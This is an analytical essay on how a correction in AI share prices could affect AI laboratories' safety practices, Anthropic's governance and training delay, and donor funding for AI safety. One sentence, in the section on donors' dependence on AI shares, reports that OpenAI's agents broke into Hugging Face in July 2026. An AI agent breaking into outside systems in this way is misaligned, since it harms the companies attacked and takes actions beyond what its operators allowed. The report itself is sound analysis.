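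Laboratories might also cut work that earns nothing. Microsoft shut its ethics and society team in early 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs and putting billions of dollars into OpenAI. It was very profitable and could easily have paid for a small team, which suggests that managers may use a round of cuts to drop work they already see as an obstacle. Work that business customers want, such as protecting their data, is much less likely to be cut than research on dangers that no customer pays to avoid.

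A third worry is that struggling laboratories will merge with richer companies. This happened even during the boom. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Elon Musk's laboratory xAI, which was spending far more than it earned, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Such deals reduce the number of rivals but give the survivors more staff and computing power. They can also end a laboratory's own safeguards. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 its leaders told staff that the talks had failed.

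Laboratories short of private money may also turn to governments. Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers of OpenAI's round, and that OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Anthropic sought Gulf money when funding conditions were better. In a July 2025 memo obtained by Wired, Amodei told staff the company would do so despite misgivings about enriching dictators.

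It is easier to refuse a government when the bank account is full. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. It had just raised $30 billion. A laboratory that needed the contract to pay its staff would have found the same decision much harder. (State money doesn't have to make AI more dangerous, since a government could also insist on slower development or better security.)

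A slump would also weaken Amodei's main hope for safer competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices spread because recruits choose laboratories that follow them, and other laboratories then copy the practices. That depends on recruits having several offers. If laboratories stop hiring, a researcher who dislikes one company's safety record may not find a job at another.

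### Safety under financial strain in other industries

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) uses data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare each airline's operating margin with its accident rate in the following year. Airlines with lower margins went on to have more accidents, and the link was clearest among the smaller carriers. The accidents can't have caused the low margins, because the margins came first, but bad management could have caused both.

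Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw dealt with that problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched US government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the owning companies' accounts. Injury rates were higher when companies had more debt, rose when cash flow fell unexpectedly, and fell when companies received a windfall. One windfall was a 2004 tax break on profits that companies brought home from abroad. A tax break doesn't make managers more competent, so the extra money probably caused the fall in injuries.

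*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) is especially relevant to Anthropic, which now has to report to shareholders every quarter. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that barely meet a forecast have often strained to do so. About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill in a year at those companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. Heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending seemed to explain part of the difference. The effect was weaker where unions were strong and where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its own injury claims.

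That last result is a bad sign for AI. A factory owner pays for some of the injuries caused by cutting corners, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the laboratory, and no laboratory pays an insurance premium that rises with the chance of a catastrophe.

Other studies found no such link or a more complicated one. Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) found no significant link between profits and accidents, though it covered fewer airlines and years than Rose's study. American airlines' accident rates also kept falling after deregulation in 1978, even though stronger competition reduced many carriers' profits. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios's *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013) found that airlines lost more bags and ran later when in financial distress, but improved once in bankruptcy.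 By then a court had stopped creditors from collecting their debts, so managers could think further ahead.

Recorded accidents can also fall in a slump without work becoming safer. *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (Jan Boone and Jan van Ours, 2006) found that reported injuries in rich countries fell when unemployment rose, but deaths didn't. The likely explanation is that workers who fear losing their jobs report fewer injuries, but can't leave a death unreported. If AI laboratories cut jobs, fewer reports of unsafe behaviour might similarly mean that staff are less willing to speak up.

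The evidence suggests that financial strain makes companies modestly less safe, especially weaker ones. That evidence comes from accidents that are common enough to measure, in industries where people know how to prevent most of them. Nobody has comparable data on AI laboratories, and a 12% increase in a rare but catastrophic risk would matter far more than the same increase in minor injuries.

### What happened to safeguards after crypto's busts

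Coinbase's worst compliance failures happened during the boom. New York's financial regulator found that by the end of 2021 the exchange had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions, because customers were joining faster than it could check them. In January 2023, during the bust, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million fine and spend another $50 million on compliance. FTX, by contrast, behaved worse in the bust. It was already misusing customers' money during the boom, but it took far more in mid-2022, when its sister trading firm, Alameda, had to repay frightened lenders.

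After FTX failed, other exchanges tried to reassure customers by publishing "proof of reserves" reports, which showed the coins they held. Readers couldn't tell from most of these reports how much an exchange owed, so they couldn't judge whether it was solvent. The accounting firm Mazars, which had prepared one for Binance, stopped doing such work for crypto companies within weeks.

It is hard to say whether security improved. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves took about $3.7 billion in crypto in 2022, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $3.4 billion in 2025. But bitcoin's price was much higher in 2025, and one theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up about $1.5 billion of that year's total.

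The failures led to prosecutions and new rules. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024, and Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Japan required exchanges to register after Mt. Gox collapsed, and tightened its rules on customers' assets after another large theft in 2018. These rules seem to have worked, since customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money in February 2023, while most other FTX customers waited until 2025.

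The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, largely because of Facebook's plan for its own currency, although people often describe it as a response to FTX. Negotiators agreed on the main terms in June 2022, between the collapses of Terra and FTX. MiCA requires stablecoin issuers to hold reserves and exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. It applied in full from the end of 2024. The crashes probably made MiCA easier to pass, but officials could act quickly because they already had a draft.

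In the United States, enforcement loosened when crypto prices recovered. Crypto companies spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. In 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, the Justice Department closed its crypto enforcement unit, and President Trump pardoned Binance's founder. But Congress passed a law that year requiring stablecoin issuers to hold safe reserves.

For AI, this suggests that a crash would be a good time to pass already drafted rules, though some might not survive the next boom. The rules might also address financial losses rather than safety. Legislators responded to crypto losses with laws to protect people's money. If AI shares crashed, the victims would be shareholders and lenders, and the natural response would be stricter accounting for chips and guarantees, which would do little to make AI models safer.

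### Anthropic's control structure

Anthropic has tried to limit its shareholders' influence over its decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The public can buy only one of the company's five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

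The seven board seats work as follows:

- **Four seats:** the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes these directors.
- **Three seats:** all voting shareholders elect these directors, but a single share that the seven co-founders control carries 50.1% of the votes. Public shareholders would lose even if they all voted together.

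A board committee can also refuse the trust's choice or removal of one particular director out of its four and put the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If staff side with the founders, that seat and the founders' three make a majority of four. This is presumably why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A falling share price can't take control away from the founders, but it can still affect their decisions. Many employees own shares, so the people who might vote on that director have a large personal interest in the price. The company may also need to sell more shares when its computing bills come due. Neither problem is urgent while the company has so much cash.

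### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The shares rose about 7% at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

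Investors may have already known about the delay, so it would be premature to conclude that they reward caution. On the first day of trading, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. This is probably the same delay, since the length and the reason match. If so, Anthropic decided on it before it had public shareholders, and the delay can't show how the company behaves under pressure from them.

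The delay is also too small to show up clearly in the share price. Suppose it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks. At a required return of 10% a year, the company would be worth

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.10^{6/52}} \approx 1.1\%$$

less, or about $21 billion out of $1.9 trillion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so a change of 1% would disappear among the other news. The cost would be larger if customers left for a rival with a better model, which is the risk Amodei had in mind when he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

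The direct effect on the arrival of dangerous AI seems even smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. It also leaves out the delay's main purpose, better security, which could be worth having even if the AI model arrived on the original date.

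Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, which outsiders can't check. Other steps look like greater sacrifices. Nolan reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It has also paused launches of new models, which directly delays revenue.

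Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

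So far, a laboratory with a huge amount of cash and no fear of its shareholders has accepted a short delay. That is some evidence that a laboratory can be cautious after listing on the stock market, but very little evidence about OpenAI, which would be taking a much bigger risk if it delayed a model while trying to raise money. The 14-day wait should provide better evidence, because Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep it each time it trains a better model, including when a rival is ahead or its own shares are falling.

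## How would a correction change spending on AI safety?

A correction would probably reduce what donors spend on AI safety, but by a smaller percentage than share prices fall, and after a delay. Laboratories would probably cut long-term research before cutting the safeguards that customers or the law require. Government spending is smaller and depends more on politics than on the stock market. The amounts are hard to predict, partly because nobody knows how much the world spends on AI safety now, even to within a factor of two.

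### Who pays for safety work

Donors publish the most data on AI safety spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose AI safety grants total about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026.

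Researchers won't spend all of that in 2026. Some money appears twice in Manifund's list because funders give to one another, and many of Coefficient's grants cover several years. Coefficient renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about a third of that, $22.7 million, in October 2026. Manifund's list also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI. In June the foundation was finalising a little over $130 million of grants in this area, and by November it hadn't named the recipients.

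If half of Coefficient's commitments are for later years and the OpenAI Foundation pays only $130 million, the donors' total for 2026 is about $1.2 billion. That is still more than a hundred times all AI safety spending in 2017, which the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated at about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

Laboratories don't publish their safety budgets. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* guesses that they spent $400–700 million on safety in 2025. But its figure for donors' spending that year, $150–250 million, is less than half of Manifund's, so its guess for laboratories could be just as far off.

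Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's costs, excluding share-based pay and other adjustments, were running at about $60 billion a year in the third quarter. If a fifth of that paid for research computing, which is a guess, safety's 6% share would be about $720 million a year, not counting salaries. The 6% figure covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

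Headcounts are inconclusive. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the laboratories' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. EA Crux Project estimates that there are 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers worldwide.

Britain has the largest easily identifiable government spending on AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has had about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has had around $10 million. Some of the British work also relies on AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among those backing the institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

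The ranges below are rough judgements from these figures.

| Source | Safety spending in 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | $0.5–3 billion | what counts as safety, and the cost of computing |
| Donors | $1.2–1.9 billion | how much of this year's commitments pay for later years |
| Governments | $0.1–0.3 billion | few publish a separate budget |

The total of $1.8–5.2 billion equals 0.2–0.6% of the roughly $920 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.

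### The collapse of FTX's Future Fund

AI safety has already lost a large donor in a crash. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By 1 September it had awarded $160 million. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

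AI safety received only a small part of FTX's money. FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. Of that, $500 million was the investment in Anthropic, so the other organisations shared about $30 million. If all $30 million came from the Future Fund, it was about a fifth of what the fund had awarded.

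The people who relied on these grants had little warning. A doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023). Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move on to other work, a small fraction of what the fund had promised.

Recipients could lose even money they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover earlier payments. FTX's administrators investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities, agreed in 2023 to repay about $27 million. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that for most recipients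 the risk lasted until November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed. Until then, a careful organisation had to keep some of the money unspent.

Funding for the field as a whole appears to have recovered within two years, though there is no consistent data series to confirm this. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for long-term causes in November 2022 while it reconsidered what it could afford. By 2024, its AI safety commitments alone were more than five times FTX's $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which at the time distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, increased its grants from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024.

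This recovery may be too encouraging a precedent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and interest in AI then grew enormously. A crash in AI shares could reduce that interest just when donors had less to give. The precedent is too gloomy in another respect, because FTX was giving away money that partly belonged to its customers, whereas nobody has to return a grant if a donor's shares lose value.

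### How far donors depend on AI shares

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny of AI laboratories increasingly depends on the laboratories' valuations. If AI shares fell, funding for checking AI systems would shrink just as the need for checks grew. Its example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

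The link is currently weaker than TNW suggests. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including just over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, now Meta. Meta's shares would probably fall in an AI slump, but the company earns its money from advertising.

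The couple also invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved that stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The move deals with a conflict of interest, but the stake's value still rises and falls with Anthropic's shares.

The OpenAI Foundation depends almost entirely on OpenAI. When the company cut the valuation it was seeking by $150 billion, the foundation's stake lost about $38 billion on paper. But the foundation plans to spend only about $1 billion a year on all its causes, which it could sustain even if OpenAI lost most of its value, provided it could sell some shares. For now, it seems short of staff rather than wealth. It had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, and in August it described its AI resilience team as "still small".

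Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The table shows how the value of these shares has changed. The October price is adjusted for the later share split.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, last private price | $58.90 | $80 billion | $50 billion |
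| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| Week of 24 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| 30 November, closing price | $106.45 | $144 billion | $90 billion |

The October pledge figure comes from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledge's value rose by about $44 billion within days in late November, an increase of at least eight times annual global spending on AI safety.

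The founders' donations may be more uncertain than the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when to give or to whom, and much of the money could go to other causes, such as global health. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

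Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion of shares, which would draw another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If a correction came before those dates, neither group could sell or donate most of their shares ahead of it, even if they saw it coming.

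Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. If share prices halved, that would fall to $18.5 billion. It would fall just as far without a crash if donors chose to give away only 5% a year, the usual minimum for American private foundations.

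### From share prices to grants

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 70% in AI shares and the rest in cash and bonds, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If the shares halve in value, its AI holding falls from $7 billion to $3.5 billion and its total assets fall to $6.5 billion. Its yearly grants fall by 35%, from $500 million to $325 million.

A fall in the foundation's budget could hurt new applicants much more than existing grantees. If the foundation had already promised $300 million of the year's grants, a fall in its total budget from $500 million to $325 million would cut the money available for new grants from $200 million to $25 million. Existing grantees would notice no change that year.

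Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Open Philanthropy's assets then fell by roughly 40%, largely because stock prices dropped, and it reduced the planned amount to $350 million.

A foundation can soften the drop by basing its grants on the average value of its endowment over three years. The table leaves out investment returns and the grants' effect on the endowment.

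| | 5% of current value | 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $500 million | $500 million |
| First year after | $325 million | $442 million |
| Second year after | $325 million | $383 million |
| Third year after | $325 million | $325 million |

Averaging gives grantees $175 million more over the two years. Since the foundation pays out 5% a year, spending that money now reduces later grants by only about $9 million a year. That seems worthwhile unless the shares keep falling.

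### What laboratories would cut

Past reorganisations suggest that companies protect the safety work their product needs today. In November 2022 Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, laid off about half the staff after a takeover that had left the company with heavy debt. Twitter's head of trust and safety said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff, and that front-line moderators were the least affected. But Twitter cut nearly all of a small team that studied whether its algorithms were biased. The protection for trust and safety didn't last either. Australia's online safety regulator later found that Twitter had lost about 30% of its trust and safety staff worldwide by May 2023.

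Long-term research can also lose out when money is plentiful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. It broke up the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. People familiar with the team's work said the team had never received that much computing power. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, so a lack of money can't explain the shortfall.

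In a slump, laboratories would therefore be likely to keep filters against misuse and security for the models themselves. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic that would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers is easier to cut, because neither customers nor regulators would notice for years. (The line isn't sharp, since laboratories use methods from safety research to make chatbots follow instructions.)

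Anthropic could afford to protect its safety work, but Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down in its prospectus how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that the safety share of published research has been falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence about budgets, because labs keep much of their research private.

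Safety teams could have more computing power after a crash than before it. In the worst scenario for 2027 and 2028, with shares down by half and credit unavailable, the world's AI computing power still grows at least 2.2-fold. If Anthropic's research computing grew as fast, the share going to safety would have to fall from 6% to below 2.7% for its safety teams to have less than they do now.

### Cheaper staff and computing

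Each dollar would also buy more after a correction. Suppose a nonprofit spends $6 million on salaries and $4 million on computing, and its grant falls by 35%, to $6.5 million. If computing prices halve and salaries fall by 10%, its previous work would cost $7.4 million, and the smaller grant would cover about 88% of it. Rents for H100 chips have already more than halved once. Salaries are harder to predict, but AI laboratories pay partly in shares, so a nonprofit's cash offer would look better after share prices fell.

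Some donors are also limited more by staff time than by money. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it wants experienced people from the laboratories to start new organisations. A correction might help with recruitment, because fewer good researchers would have several lucrative offers. But it could also discourage some founders, since people whose shares have just halved in value may feel less able to give up a salary.

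Governments could gain in the same way. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the British and American institutes have struggled to keep staff. The institutes' budgets don't depend directly on AI share prices, and Britain sets departmental budgets several years ahead. A recession could still squeeze public spending, and ministers might decide that AI no longer mattered much. A grant from an AI company to a public research fund would be less secure than an institute's own budget.

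### Selling early, reserves and longer grants

A foundation can limit the drop in its grants by selling some AI shares before they fall. If the foundation in the example moved half of its AI holding into cash before the crash, its grants afterward would be about $413 million instead of $325 million. But if AI shares doubled after the move, its grants would be $675 million instead of $850 million.

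In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke token. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million and sold the tokens that year. The token peaked in October 2021 and then lost about 90% of its value by the end of 2022. By selling, the institute gave up the chance to sell at the peak, but it could plan its spending in dollars.

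Some donors have a reason to keep AI shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in 2017 that a charity may benefit from investing in the industry whose harms it fights, because it has the most money when the harm is greatest. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise, and safety donors who own them will have more to spend. The argument is weaker if shares fall because of interest rates or price competition, since AI could keep getting more dangerous while donors get poorer. Most future safety money is already in AI shares, so selling a substantial part seems sensible once the owners are free to sell.

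Cash reserves protect grantees from a sudden drop in funding, but money held in reserve pays for no work. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they get today is worth more than money they get in two years. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years have especially little reason to save.

Multi-year grants help organisations hire people who want a secure job. They also commit the donor to projects that may disappoint and leave less money for new applicants after a market fall. The donor may also become unable to pay what it promised, as happened with the Future Fund when FTX collapsed. Paying the whole grant at the start removes that risk, but the donor then loses most of its influence over a project that goes badly.

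Having several donors offers less protection when their wealth comes from the same industry. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. Their money comes largely from Facebook, Google and Skype fortunes, and Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which makes it more independent but rules out what may soon be the largest source of money for AI safety.
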